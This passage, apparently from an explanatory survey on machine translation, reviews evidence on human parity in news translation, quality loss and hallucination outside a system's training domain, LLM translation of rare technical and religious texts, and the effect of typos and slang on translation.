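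They then recruited new judges, all native Czech speakers, including six professional translators with at least eight years' experience. The judges could read the whole English article and saw two Czech versions side by side, without knowing that one was a machine's. They scored up to ten consecutive sentences from each of 53 articles, with separate marks from 0 to 10 for adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency (whether it reads well in Czech) and overall quality. This table gives the share of sentences on which each version scored higher.

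| Judges | Question | CUBBITT higher | Agency higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-professionals | Adequacy | 52% | 26% |
| Non-professionals | Fluency | 26% | 48% |
| Non-professionals | Overall | 41% | 38% |
| Professionals | Adequacy | 49% | 33% |
| Professionals | Fluency | 23% | 64% |
| Professionals | Overall | 32% | 56% |

All of these differences are significant except the one in the non-professionals' overall scores. CUBBITT therefore conveyed meaning better than the agency, even according to professionals who had the context. That is a stronger result than Microsoft's, but it is not superhuman translation, because the same professionals preferred the agency's version overall by a wide margin. Professionals gave more weight to fluency than non-professionals did.

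When six of the judges classified the errors in 405 sentences, they found that the agency more often added, omitted or distorted information, while CUBBITT more often picked the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. Missing context caused errors in 11.7 per cent of CUBBITT's sentences and 5.2 per cent of the agency's, which is unsurprising because CUBBITT translated each sentence separately.

What translators add or omit depends partly on the client's instructions. In 2019, WMT's organisers told the translation agencies not to add or remove information. On that year's articles, the human translation scored 91.2 and CUBBITT 86.9. Popel and colleagues argue that these scores can't settle whether CUBBITT conveys meaning better, because WMT did not score adequacy and fluency separately. But WMT asked its judges how adequately the translation expressed the source, so the result counts against the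 claim that CUBBITT is generally better at conveying meaning.

Barrault and colleagues also had judges score the 2019 Czech translations as isolated sentences, as in 2018, and the human version still scored highest. So the missing context can't fully explain why CUBBITT beat the human translation in 2018. The most likely explanation is that the human translation was weaker that year, although the articles were different too.

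Popel and colleagues also ran a "Translation Turing test". Participants saw 100 unconnected English sentences, each with one Czech translation, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. About half of the translations were human. Of the 16 people who saw Google Translate's output mixed with human translations, 15 distinguished the two significantly better than chance. Of the 15 who saw CUBBITT's, only six did, and the nine who didn't included three professional translators.

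This shows that CUBBITT was much closer to human writing than Google's system of the time, but not that people couldn't tell the difference. The lowest accuracy in the CUBBITT group was 56 per cent, so even the nine who "failed" were right more often than not. Nine people guessing would almost never all score that high. Each person judged only 100 sentences, so they needed about 60 per cent accuracy to pass, and showing the sentences in isolation hid context errors that might have identified the machine translations.

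CUBBITT's developers were fairly careful about the scope of their claim. They wrote that highly qualified translators with unlimited time would probably beat any system, and that they had compared CUBBITT with an agency whose translators work under time pressure. They recommended that future tests use several human translations, ideally from agencies that charge different prices. They also left open whether the result would hold for other languages or kinds of text. Within news, CUBBITT seemed to do best on business and politics and worst on entertainment and the arts, though 53 articles are too few to be sure.

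### What professionals found when they marked every error

In the largest of these studies, Freitag and colleagues developed their MQM weights. They took news translations from WMT's 2020 competition, covering 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. They chose ten translations of each segment, including three by humans for English to German and two for Chinese to English. Six professional translators per direction marked the errors with the full document available. Three of them worked on each segment, which produced more than 100,000 segment annotations.

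The English-to-German results were as follows:

| Translation | Average penalty | Rank under MQM | Rank by WMT's judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 0.91 | 2 | 4 |
| Human P (paraphrase) | 1.41 | 3 | 10 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 2.02 | 4 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2.25 | 5 | 2 |
| eTranslation | 2.33 | 6 | 9 |
| Tencent | 2.35 | 7 | 6 |
| Huoshan | 2.45 | 8 | 7 |
| Online-B | 2.48 | 9 | 5 |
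| Online-A | 2.99 | 10 | 8 |

The best machine's MQM penalty was 2.7 times that of the best human translation. WMT's judges, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked two machines ahead of Human A and put Human P last. Linguists had produced Human P by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could, and Freitag and colleagues think WMT's judges marked it down because it was not literal. Under MQM, a judge who dislikes an unusual wording has to point to an actual error.

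From Chinese to English, the two human translations had MQM penalties of 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine system had 5.03. The crowd workers' ranking was very unreliable here. They had ranked a human translation last and a system called DiDi_NLP second, but DiDi_NLP came ninth under MQM.

Most of the gap came from mistranslated words and phrases. From English to German, the machines lost over four times as many points for these as the two ordinary human translations did. Humans did worse than the machines on additions in both directions, and on omissions when translating from Chinese to English. That matches what Popel and colleagues found for Czech, so it is probably a real strength of the machines.

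A sceptic might suspect that MQM creates the gap by making judges hunt for errors. Freitag and colleagues guarded against this by having separate groups of professionals and crowd workers score the same translations on a simple scale from 0 to 6. These are the scores of the best human translation and the best machine under each kind of judge:

| Direction | Judges | Best human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
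| English to German | Crowd workers | 5.31 | 5.11 |
| English to German | Professionals | 5.16 | 3.95 |
| Chinese to English | Crowd workers | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Chinese to English | Professionals | 4.34 | 4.03 |

Since the scale was the same, the difference must come mostly from the judges. This is much better evidence than the 2018 retests that professional judges matter, although six professionals per direction is still not a large group.

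### Why parity survived for English to German

Freitag and colleagues did not test Facebook's 2019 system or that year's articles, so their results don't directly refute the parity that Toral accepted. But they found that the strongest English-to-German systems in the next year's competition were well behind two ordinary professional translations. This makes it doubtful that the 2019 result showed machines had caught up with human translators, since they are unlikely to have fallen back within a year.

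Toral suggested that the human translation in the 2019 test may not have been as good as it could be. Results in the other two directions support this. The Russian translator was reliable, with no segment on which only the human failed, and the claim of parity did not hold. From German to English, the machine tied with one human translation and lost to a better one. From English to German there was only one human translation, so the test could not show whether a better one would have changed the result. WMT had also told its agencies to translate as literally as possible and keep the original sentence breaks, which is useful for scoring machines but takes away some of a good translator's advantages.

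The test was also less sensitive than the later one. Toral had two translators rank about 300 sentences, while Freitag and colleagues had three professionals mark the errors in each of 1,418 segments. The first kind of test could easily miss a moderate human lead that the second could detect.

### All of it was news

A user can't infer from any of these comparisons how a system would translate a medical record or a text message, because the test articles came from news sites and the developers had also prepared their systems for news. Ng and colleagues gained about one BLEU point in English-to-German translation, and two in Russian-to-English, just by training their models a little longer on news text. CUBBITT's human-translated training data came mostly from film subtitles, but all of its back-translated data was news.

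A system's average score over news articles also doesn't reliably predict how well it will translate the next one. Freitag and colleagues found that human translations from English to German had a penalty of around 1 on nearly every document. Machine translations came close to that on some documents but were far worse on others, and different systems tended to do badly on the same documents.

*Performance of machine translators in translating French medical research abstracts to English* describes an early test on only ten abstracts, in which human judges rated CUBBITT slightly above DeepL and Google Translate and tended to prefer its output to the journals' original English. If the English came first, the French was presumably a translation, and the systems had the easy task of translating it back into its original language, as Microsoft's had on half of its test set.

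Barrault and colleagues summarise a more informative side test from WMT's 2019 competition, in which a separate team had leading English-to-Czech systems translate audit reports and one agreement. The systems came close to human quality on the audit reports, with slightly worse terminology. Their translations of the agreement were practically useless, because no system handled its specially defined terms or translated them consistently.

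## How much worse do systems translate text unlike their training data?

WMT's 2019 systems translated the agreement badly, which is one example of a general weakness. A system can translate medicine leaflets almost perfectly but produce nonsense for a line of film dialogue in the same language.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, measured how far quality can fall. They trained five German-to-English encoder–decoder systems, each on one domain: European Union law, medical documents, software, the Koran or film subtitles. A sixth system trained on all five. These are the BLEU scores of each system on each kind of text:

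| Training data | Law | Medical | Software | Koran | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 12.1 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Medical | 3.9 | 39.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Software | 1.9 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Koran | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Subtitles | 7.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 25.9 |
| All five | 30.5 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 17.9 | 26.4 |

BLEU scores for different texts aren't comparable, so the table is best read down each column, which compares systems on the same text. On legal text, the law system scored 31.1 and the medical system 3.9. The system trained on everything did nearly as well as the law system, so the legal text wasn't unusually hard.

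The experiment had no human baseline. A translator who has only ever subtitled films would also struggle with a drug licence, so a drop in a machine's score does not refute parity unless a human translation of the same text, scored in the same way, scores higher. The five domains also differ from each other much more than, say, parliamentary debates and news commentary do, so the table shows something close to a worst case.

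Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a similar test with a Transformer trained on medical text. It scored 61.5 on medical text, 25.3 on law, 17.1 on software, 3.4 on subtitles and 1.1 on the Koran, so the newer architecture had not solved the problem. They also trained a system on mostly legal text to translate German into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. Its score fell from 52.5 on legal text to 18.9 on blog posts. For a language that small, translations may exist in only a few domains, which could rule out the obvious remedy of adding blog posts to the training data.

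### Unknown words and unfamiliar senses

Unfamiliar text contains more words that never occurred in training. A neural system splits such a word into smaller pieces and translates from those. In a separate test on news, Koehn and Knowles found that their neural system translated 60 per cent of unseen words correctly, partly because many were names that it could copy. But it mistranslated the German verb "einkesselte" in a sentence about police closing in on a man, so the English said that the police "stabbed him". An older statistical system, which pieced translations together from stored phrases, left the verb in German, which is no better as a translation but lets the reader see that something is missing.

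Unseen words made up 2 per cent of the medical test text used by Müller and colleagues, 9 per cent of the legal text and 18 to 20 per cent of the other three. These shares broadly match the pattern of scores, but software text had the most unseen words and the medical system still translated it much better than subtitles or the Koran. This is partly because subtitles and the Koran get low BLEU scores from any system. But the medical system also did worse on them relative to a system trained on all five domains, reaching 38 per cent of that system's score on software text, 18 per cent on subtitles and 7 per cent on the Koran. Something besides unseen words must therefore be lowering the scores.

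Systems can also mistranslate familiar words whose usual meaning changes with the subject. *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) gives the example of "administer", which becomes "verabreicht" in German when a nurse administers a drug and "verwaltet" when a lawyer administers an estate. A system trained only on medical text has learned only "verabreicht" and is likely to use it in legal text too.

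### How fluent text replaces the translation

The worst failures, which don't depend on any particular word, are *hallucinations*, fluent output with little or no connection to the source. For example, the medical translation system of Müller and colleagues translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

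It can happen because the decoder bases each word on what it has already written as well as on the source. The probability of a whole translation is a product with one factor per word:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the source text and y₁, y₂ and so on are the words of the translation. If the source resembles nothing in the training data, the encoder's numbers give the decoder little useful information. The words already written still predict the next one very well, because they resemble the start of a sentence the system has trained on many times. The design doesn't force the output to cover every word of the source.

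Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trace part of the problem to *exposure bias*, a mismatch between training and use. During training, the decoder always receives the correct previous words from a human translation and can learn to rely on them heavily, but in use it receives its own previous words, which may be wrong.

They tested the idea on a system trained on medical text. For German sentences from the other four domains, they computed the probability the system gave to each word of the correct English translation, and to each word of a random English sentence of equal length from the medical test set. The correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable. The system's probabilities therefore favor the correct translation over a hallucination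 mainly at the start of the sentence. For medical source sentences, the later words showed a similar pattern, but the correct opening had a much larger lead, so the system rarely produced a wrong one.

One of their examples seems to show this. The source, from the Koran, is "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", roughly "So do not listen to the deniers". The system translated this as "Do not drive or use machines". It probably took "Do not" from the German "nicht" and then continued as medicine leaflets usually do.

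The theory also makes sense of the surprising finding that considering more candidate translations can produce more hallucinations. Decoders usually keep several partial translations going at once and choose the most probable at the end. When Wang and Sennrich increased the number from 1 to 50, hallucinations rose from 27 to 39 per cent of translations outside the medical domain. More bad openings survived the early steps, and some of them led to the most probable complete translation.

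As a remedy, the researchers had the system generate four complete translations of each training sentence and trained it to favour those closest to the human translation, so that it learned from its own output. With the usual search width, this cut hallucinations outside the domain from 33 to 26 per cent. The reduction supports their explanation, exposure bias, but most of the hallucinations remained, so it can't be the whole cause.

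Müller and colleagues are more useful on parity because they counted hallucinations in human translations too. The lead author rated 100 sentences per domain without knowing who or what had produced each translation. He judged adequacy (accuracy of meaning) against the German source, and fluency without seeing it. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

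| Translation | Hallucinations, medical text | Hallucinations, other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2% | 2% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |

On medical text, the neural system matched the human translations in accuracy and fluency. Outside that domain, the statistical system produced far fewer hallucinations, but its English was less fluent. Only 2 per cent of its Koran translations were fluent, compared with 36 per cent for the neural system. The two systems had almost the same average BLEU score on the four unfamiliar domains, 11.8 and 11.7, so BLEU did not show that the neural system was much more likely to mislead a reader.

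This comparison shows a real gap between human and machine on the same text, though it relies on a single rater. It also somewhat favours the humans, because the translators of the subtitles and the Koran were presumably used to those kinds of text, while the system had trained on neither.

### A system trained for an insurance company

Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, studied the opposite case, in which a system had plenty of relevant training data. Working at a multinational insurer, they built systems to translate from German into English, French and Italian. They trained each system on 500,000 to 1.2 million segments from the insurer's domain and many more general ones, and added the company's own terminology.

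The researchers had external translators who regularly worked for the insurer translate the test documents: a description of business processes for English, and a text on sales training for French and Italian. They made a mixed version of each document, taking about half the segments from the human translation and half from the machine's. Ten of the insurer's in-house translators corrected these mixed versions. The researchers told them everything was machine output, so that they would be equally strict with every segment. The translators corrected errors but not style, and flagged wrong terminology, omissions and typographical errors. The table gives the share of segments with each problem.

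| Into | Translation | Wrong terminology | Omission | Corrected at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Human | 5.3% | 0.7% | 13.3% |
| English | Machine | 10.0% | 3.3% | 24.7% |
| French | Human | 11.4% | 5.9% | 28.3% |
| French | Machine | 16.4% | 5.0% | 37.8% |
| Italian | Human | 7.4% | 1.6% | 26.6% |
| Italian | Machine | 7.7% | 0.4% | 20.2% |

The only significant differences in this table are in English and French, where translators corrected the machine's version more often than the human one. In Italian, they corrected the human version slightly more often. These results are impressive for a machine, given the specialised subject and the experience of the human translators it was compared with.

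Fischer and Läubli's study does not show parity, and they say they would have needed a larger sample to judge that. With 150 segments per version in English, even twice as many terminology errors in the machine-translated segments could be due to chance. Across the three languages, the translators flagged wrong terminology in 73 of 636 machine-translated segments and 53 of 631 human-translated ones.

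The design also hides some strengths of human translation. The in-house translators ignored style, and mixing the two versions created inconsistencies even where each version was consistent on its own. In the French text, for example, one version translated the German for "sole proprietorship" as "raison individuelle" and the other as "entreprise individuelle", and a translator flagged the switch.

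The study included no general-purpose system, so it can't show how much the insurance data contributed. But the 2017 experiment had already shown how much depends on training data, and in this study systems trained on insurance data came close to specialist translators. The gap outside news therefore seems to depend partly on a system's training data and not to be a fixed limit of machine translation.

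### What large language models changed

An LLM's training data include text from so many domains that hardly any modern subject is completely new to it. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Salute the Classic*, tested whether this removes the problem. They further trained copies of Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, on German–English translations from one of the same five domains.

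The LLMs beat newly trained encoder–decoder systems both inside and outside the training domain, but they still translated much worse outside it. On legal text, the smaller LLM scored 62.0 BLEU after training on law and about 22 after training on the Koran. The 2017 system trained on the Koran scored 0.4 on legal text. The test sentences differ, so the comparison with 2017 is rough, but the smaller LLM was clearly still translating.

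Its mistakes had changed too. One sentence says pipettes must stay in their "Folienverpackung", or foil packaging. "Folie" can also mean a presentation slide, and the model trained on software texts wrote "slide pack". For "Tatort", a crime scene, the medical model wrote "the scene of the accident". Both translations use the wrong sense of a word in an otherwise reasonable sentence. A reader might well miss these errors, but they are much closer to the source than a warning about driving.

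In a separate test, Pang and colleagues compared the LLM with a system that used the older encoder–decoder design and had trained on a hundred times as many sentence pairs. The LLM did better on common words, but rare words remained a weakness. Among words with a frequency of only three or four, it translated 35 per cent correctly and left out 13 per cent, while the encoder–decoder system translated 42 per cent correctly and left out 9 per cent.

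There was no human baseline here either, and Llama 2 is far behind current models. Ordinary users also wouldn't narrow a general model by training it on the Koran alone. When the researchers trained the larger Llama 2 model on all five domains together, it beat the specialised versions in four and was only 0.3 BLEU points behind in the fifth. This suggests a big enough model with broad enough training data doesn't need a specialist version for each subject.

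### Drug recipes in ancient Greek

Recent models do best on common vocabulary and can still fail badly when a text is full of rare terms. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on translating two works that the physician Galen wrote in Greek in the second century. *On Mixtures* explains a medical theory and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a collection of recipes that nobody had translated into English. Each model translated ten passages of about 215 words from each work.

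At least two specialists marked the errors in every translation without knowing which model had produced it, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They used a version of MQM with an extra level of severity:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

A single critical error in a 215-word passage lowers the score by about 12 points, so a translation could contain one and still reach the pass mark of 87. The researchers therefore also applied a stricter rule, under which any critical error meant failure.

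| | *On Mixtures* | *Composition of Drugs* |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Critical errors in 30 translations | 5 | 57 |
| Passed on score alone | 97% | 63% |
| Passed the strict rule | 87% | 43% |

Two of the recipe passages account for most of the difference in average scores. On one of them, GPT-5 made 13 critical errors and scored 0, while Gemini scored 66. Without those two passages, the average for the drug book rises to 91.4, but the strict pass rate only to 54 per cent, because some otherwise good passages also contained isolated critical errors.

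The two failed passages contained far more rare words than the others. Zainaldin and colleagues counted a word as rare if it occurred fewer than 50 times in a corpus of 10 million words of ancient Greek. Rare words made up 41 and 43 per cent of the failed passages, and no more than 24 per cent of any other passage. Across the ten recipe passages, the correlation between the share of rare words and translation quality was −0.97. Without the two extreme cases, it weakens to −0.71 and falls just short of statistical significance. The data are therefore clearer evidence that quality collapses at very high levels of rarity than that it declines steadily.

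The models may also have done better on *On Mixtures* because its published translations could have been in their training data. The researchers think this played some part, but it can't easily explain why quality varied so much within the untranslated book, where passages of ordinary prose scored nearly as well as *On Mixtures*.

The specialists did not score any human translations, so there is no human pass rate to compare with the 43 per cent. A Galen scholar would surely do better on words like "elelisphakos", which means sage. But experts don't know exactly what some of the minerals in the recipes were, so a human translation might not always have passed either.

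### An audit of Buddhist scriptures

Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon, is another language with little training data. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each translate 1,700 passages, with extra reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The 6,800 translations were too many to check by hand, so a program compared each one with three published human translations and flagged 1,203 that were unusually far from them in meaning. Three LLM judges then decided by majority whether each flagged translation was wrong or just different.

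They accepted 865 as valid and found major errors, meaning ones that would mislead a reader, in 169. That is 2.5 per cent of all the translations, but it is a minimum, because one of the authors checked 200 unflagged translations and found three more major errors. At that rate, there would be about 80 among all the unflagged translations. On a sample that the author had also labelled, the judges found two thirds of the major errors, and a third of the errors they reported as major were not major by his labels.

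Grok 4.3 made 116 of the 169 major errors, and GPT-5.5 made nine. The most common kind was missing text, followed by mistranslated religious terms and confusion over who does what to whom. In one passage, the daughters of the demon Māra promise to catch the Buddha and bring him under their father's control. In one model's translation, they instead promise to tie up their father, saying "you will be under our control". The English reads smoothly, so only someone with the Pali or another translation would notice the mistake. The judges attributed only 20 of the major errors to added or hallucinated content, so text with no connection to the source, which was common in the 2019 and 2020 tests, seems to have become rare.

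Metzger and colleagues used the human translations only as a reference and did not check them for errors, so the audit can't show whether the models match human translators. It may also overstate the models' quality, because the human translations of these passages are freely available online and the models may have trained on them.

### Expert texts with a human baseline

*DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did include a human translator. Its benchmark has 200 long specialist texts, including academic papers, contracts and literature, to translate between Chinese and English. For each text, experts wrote a checklist of points that a translation must get right. The checklist for a breast cancer guideline includes the standard names of several tumour types, and the one for a joint-venture contract includes both halves of the promise to "hold harmless and defend" the other party.

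An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the checklists and looked for other errors. It gave up to 60 points for accuracy, 20 for fluency and 20 for suitable style and handling of cultural references.

| Translation | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.2 | 49.8 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5 | 76.7 | 48.7 | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 46.7 | 13.1 | 11.4 |
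| GPT-4o | 39.9 | 20.4 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| Google Translate | 37.1 | 19.0 | 10.1 | 8.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that even the best models still trail human experts, but their evidence for the experts' 3.5-point lead is weak. They kept a text only if two leading models had each failed on at least eight of its checkpoints, which made the test harder for models than a normal sample of specialist work would be.

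Using Gemini as the judge is a bigger problem. On a sample of translations by four models, it gave scores 8 to 17 points higher than human experts did, depending on the model. If the difference varies that much between models, Gemini's scores aren't reliable enough to rank a human against GPT-5. The gap between either of them and Google Translate is far too large to be explained by this variation.

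In December 2025 the researchers reran the benchmark with more detailed instructions for the models and a newer judge. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 46.1 the first time, scored 73.9. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 75.8. The researchers did not rescore the human translation, so its 80.2 can't be compared with the new scores.

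## What do typing errors, slang and speech-recognition errors do to a translation?

A text on a familiar subject can still be hard to translate because of how it is written. For example, the restaurant review "waiter was sooo rude smh, never agian" has a stretched word, an internet acronym and a typing error. In 2018, a few such errors could turn a decent translation into nonsense. Newer models recover from most misspellings, but slang and casual grammar still cause mistakes. There is little direct evidence of how well human translators do on the same text.

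### Kinds of noise

Not all kinds of noise cause the same problems. Michel and Neubig (2018) collected many of the examples here from the discussion site Reddit for *MTNT*.

- **Random character changes** come from a program that swaps, drops, doubles or replaces letters. Researchers can control the amount exactly, but the result may not look much like what people type.
- **Natural typing and spelling errors** include "recieve" and "could of". Some of them produce another real word, such as "form" for "from", which a simple spell-checker accepts.
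- **Deliberate non-standard spelling**, as in "wanna" or "NOPE", conveys a tone, so correcting it loses something.
- **Slang and emoji** may contain no error at all. A system either knows that "smh" stands for "shaking my head" or has to guess.
- **Mixed languages** occur in sentences like "This is so kawaii", where the last word is Japanese for "cute".
- **Speech-recognition errors** arise when a program writes down what somebody said. The program usually outputs real words, so "recognise speech" can become "wreck a nice beach", which is perfectly spelled.

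### How one wrong letter changes the input

Most translation systems first use a program called a tokenizer to cut text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of pieces. One common way to build the vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly join the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in the training text. Frequent words end up as one piece, while rare words stay split into several.

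Suppose that "weather" is frequent enough to be a single piece. To translate "The weather is nice", the system looks up one vector for that word, which its training data paired with the German "Wetter" thousands of times. If somebody types "waether", the vocabulary has no such piece, so the tokenizer might cut the word into "wa", "eth" and "er". A person can see that only two letters are swapped, but the network gets three vectors that it learned from other words, none of them related to weather. Unless the misspelling was itself common in the training data, the system has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

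Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, counted the pieces into which tokenizers split words. The tokenizer of a small English–French system used 1.25 pieces per word on clean English and 2.71 after a program replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the figure rose from 1.24 to 2.23, a fairly similar increase, although GPT-3.5 handled the errors far better.

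Cutting words into pieces is therefore only part of the problem. Early systems that processed single letters instead also failed on misspelled text. A network trained only on correct spelling is unlikely to treat "waether" as "weather", whether it receives the word in pieces or letter by letter.

### Measuring the damage

The usual measure compares a system's score on noisy text with its score on a clean version of the same text:

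relative score = score on noisy text / score on clean text

A system's relative score is its score on noisy text divided by its score on the clean version, with both measured against the same reference translation. A system that gets 40 BLEU on clean text and 10 on the noisy version has a relative score of 0.25. Some researchers subtract the two scores instead. Either method separates the effect of noise from the system's general quality and the difficulty of the subject.

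The effect of noise is easy to measure when researchers add the noise themselves, because they already have the clean text for comparison. With real comments, somebody has to write a clean version. Michel and Neubig's test set doesn't have one, so a low score on it may be due to the misspellings, the slang or the topics discussed on Reddit.

The reference translation is a harder problem, because a translator could correctly render "gooooaaaalllll" as the ordinary word for "goal" or as a stretched version of it. *When the Gold Standard Isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) compares the translation rules behind four collections of social-media text: FooTweets (English tweets about the 2014 World Cup, translated into German), MMTC and PFSMB (both French posts translated into English), and RoCS-MT (translated English Reddit comments).

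| In the source | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Stretched words | Standardise | Reproduce | Reproduce | Reproduce |
| "gonna", "u" | Standardise | Standardise | Standardise | Reproduce |
| "TBH" ("to be honest") | Spell out | Spell out | Use an equivalent | Use an equivalent |
| Hashtags | Copy | Copy | Translate | Translate if part of the sentence |
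| Emoji | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |

All four collections agree that a translator should correct plain mistakes. They disagree about nearly everything that conveys tone.

These choices can change a score more than a real difference in quality does. Google's Gemma 2 scored 77.8 on MMTC under COMET when Nishimwe and colleagues gave it no special instructions, and 86.6 when the prompt included MMTC's own rules. A large part of the gain came from usernames, which several models tended to leave out unless told to keep them. On RoCS-MT, its score fell from 76.4 to 74.5 when the prompt included PFSMB's rules, because it reproduced slang that the reference translation had standardised.

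Metrics that don't use a reference translation also have this problem. One of them, COMET-Kiwi, gave lower scores to translations that kept the non-standard style, even where the rules required it.

### Early systems failed badly

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three encoder–decoder systems on transcripts of TED talks. For natural noise, they collected real mistakes from Wikipedia edits and from the writing of language learners, then replaced every word for which they had a mistake on file. For synthetic noise, they swapped two letters in each word of four letters or more, or replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard. These are the BLEU scores for German to English:

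| System | Processes text as | Clean | Natural errors | Swapped letters | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematus | Word pieces | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| char2char | Single letters | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| charCNN | Words built from letters | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 |

With natural errors, the relative scores were between 0.31 and 0.42. With one mistyped letter in every word, Nematus practically stopped translating. These are stress tests, though, since about 40 per cent of the words in the German text with natural errors contained a mistake, and few people make that many.

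Belinkov and Bisk tried running a spell-checker on the text before giving it to Google Translate, taking the checker's first suggestion each time. For German, natural errors had cut the score from 38.7 to 18.6, and the spell-checker raised it to 25.0. For Czech, the spell-checker lowered the score slightly, probably because a misspelled Czech word could often be any of several grammatical forms.

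Another remedy is to train on noisy text, but training on one kind of error may not help with another. Belinkov and Bisk built a simple French-to-English system that ignored the order of letters within a word. Training it on keyboard errors raised its score on keyboard errors from 4.3 to 29.8, but its score on natural errors only from 12.6 to 13.2. Training it on natural errors mainly improved its score on natural errors.

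Training on a broader mixture of artificial errors works better. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), such a mixture recovered between 20 per cent (Czech) and 50 per cent (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural spelling errors. The mixture made no significant difference on Michel and Neubig's Reddit comments, so something other than spelling must have caused most of the trouble there.

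### What was difficult about Reddit

Michel and Neubig chose comments that differed sharply from clean text. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word missing from a large clean corpus and a part that was very improbable according to a language model trained on that corpus. They discarded the most extreme cases and had professionals translate the rest between English and French and between English and Japanese. Their test set, MTNT, has about 1,000 sentences in each translation direction.

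Even after this selection, the English comments had only 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words. That is ten times the rate in a news test set, but nowhere near the 40 per cent in Belinkov and Bisk's German experiment. An ordinary encoder–decoder system scored 33.5 BLEU on English-to-French news and 21.8 on the comments. Further training on other Reddit comments raised the second figure to 29.7. (Since the two texts differ, the gain from training is more informative than the gap.)

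One of their French comments begins "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque", which the human translator rendered as "I miss sulking in the underground". The system wrote "I do not know what is going on in the metro". After the extra training, it wrote "I do not want to be in the metro", nearly the opposite of what the person said. The French is spelled correctly. The system failed because of an idiom for sulking and a loose word order that is common in speech but rare in the parliamentary debates and news commentary it had trained on.

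WMT then ran a competition on this kind of text. Eleven teams translated a new set of Reddit comments, and professional translators rated the results from 1 to 100 (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019, *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*).

| Direction | Baseline BLEU | Best BLEU | Best average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 22.1 | 41.4 | 75.5 |
| French to English | 25.6 | 47.9 | 85.3 |
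| English to Japanese | 8.4 | 17.7 | 66.5 |
| Japanese to English | 5.8 | 16.4 | 74.1 |

Much of this improvement had little to do with noise. Charles University's team started with a large Transformer designed for news, which already scored more than 10 BLEU points above the baseline between English and French. Further training on Reddit comments added a little over two points. Naver Labs Europe, which won in most translation directions, gained more than five points by removing badly matched sentence pairs from its training data, which also reduced hallucinations.

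The remaining mistakes were often about form. Some systems garbled words in capitals. Naver's system dropped a Japanese smiley made of punctuation marks, while one from the Japanese company NTT kept it but did worse on a standard emoji. For English to Japanese, Naver's system had the higher BLEU score, but the translators preferred NTT's output. Li and colleagues found NTT's Japanese more colloquial, though still more formal than is usual on social media.

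For the next year's task, described in *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, Specia, Li and colleagues (2020) had raters mark errors that could do harm. These were errors that might mislead a reader on matters such as health, safety or money, that reversed a negation, or that added an insult. One of the three test sets came from Wikipedia editors' comments, many of which were abusive. The researchers chose these comments partly by running their own translation system and looking for signs of mistranslation, such as a swear word that appeared only in the translation. They acknowledge that this favours comments that were hard for that system.

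In 2020, the eTranslation team reported that its systems did better on the noisy test sets than on WMT's news. The team thought varied training data had already made the systems robust. It's hard to tell whether this is right from scores on different texts, but later experiments support it.

### Larger models lose much less

Peters and Martins corrupted between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in one set of clean sentences and compared four kinds of model. The OPUS models are small encoder–decoder systems that each handle one language pair. NLLB is Meta's encoder–decoder system for 202 languages. Tower is an LLM trained further for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose LLM.

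For each model, they fitted a straight line through the results:

loss in COMET points = b × share of words corrupted

The slope b estimates how many points the model would lose if every word had an error. This table gives the results for English to French:

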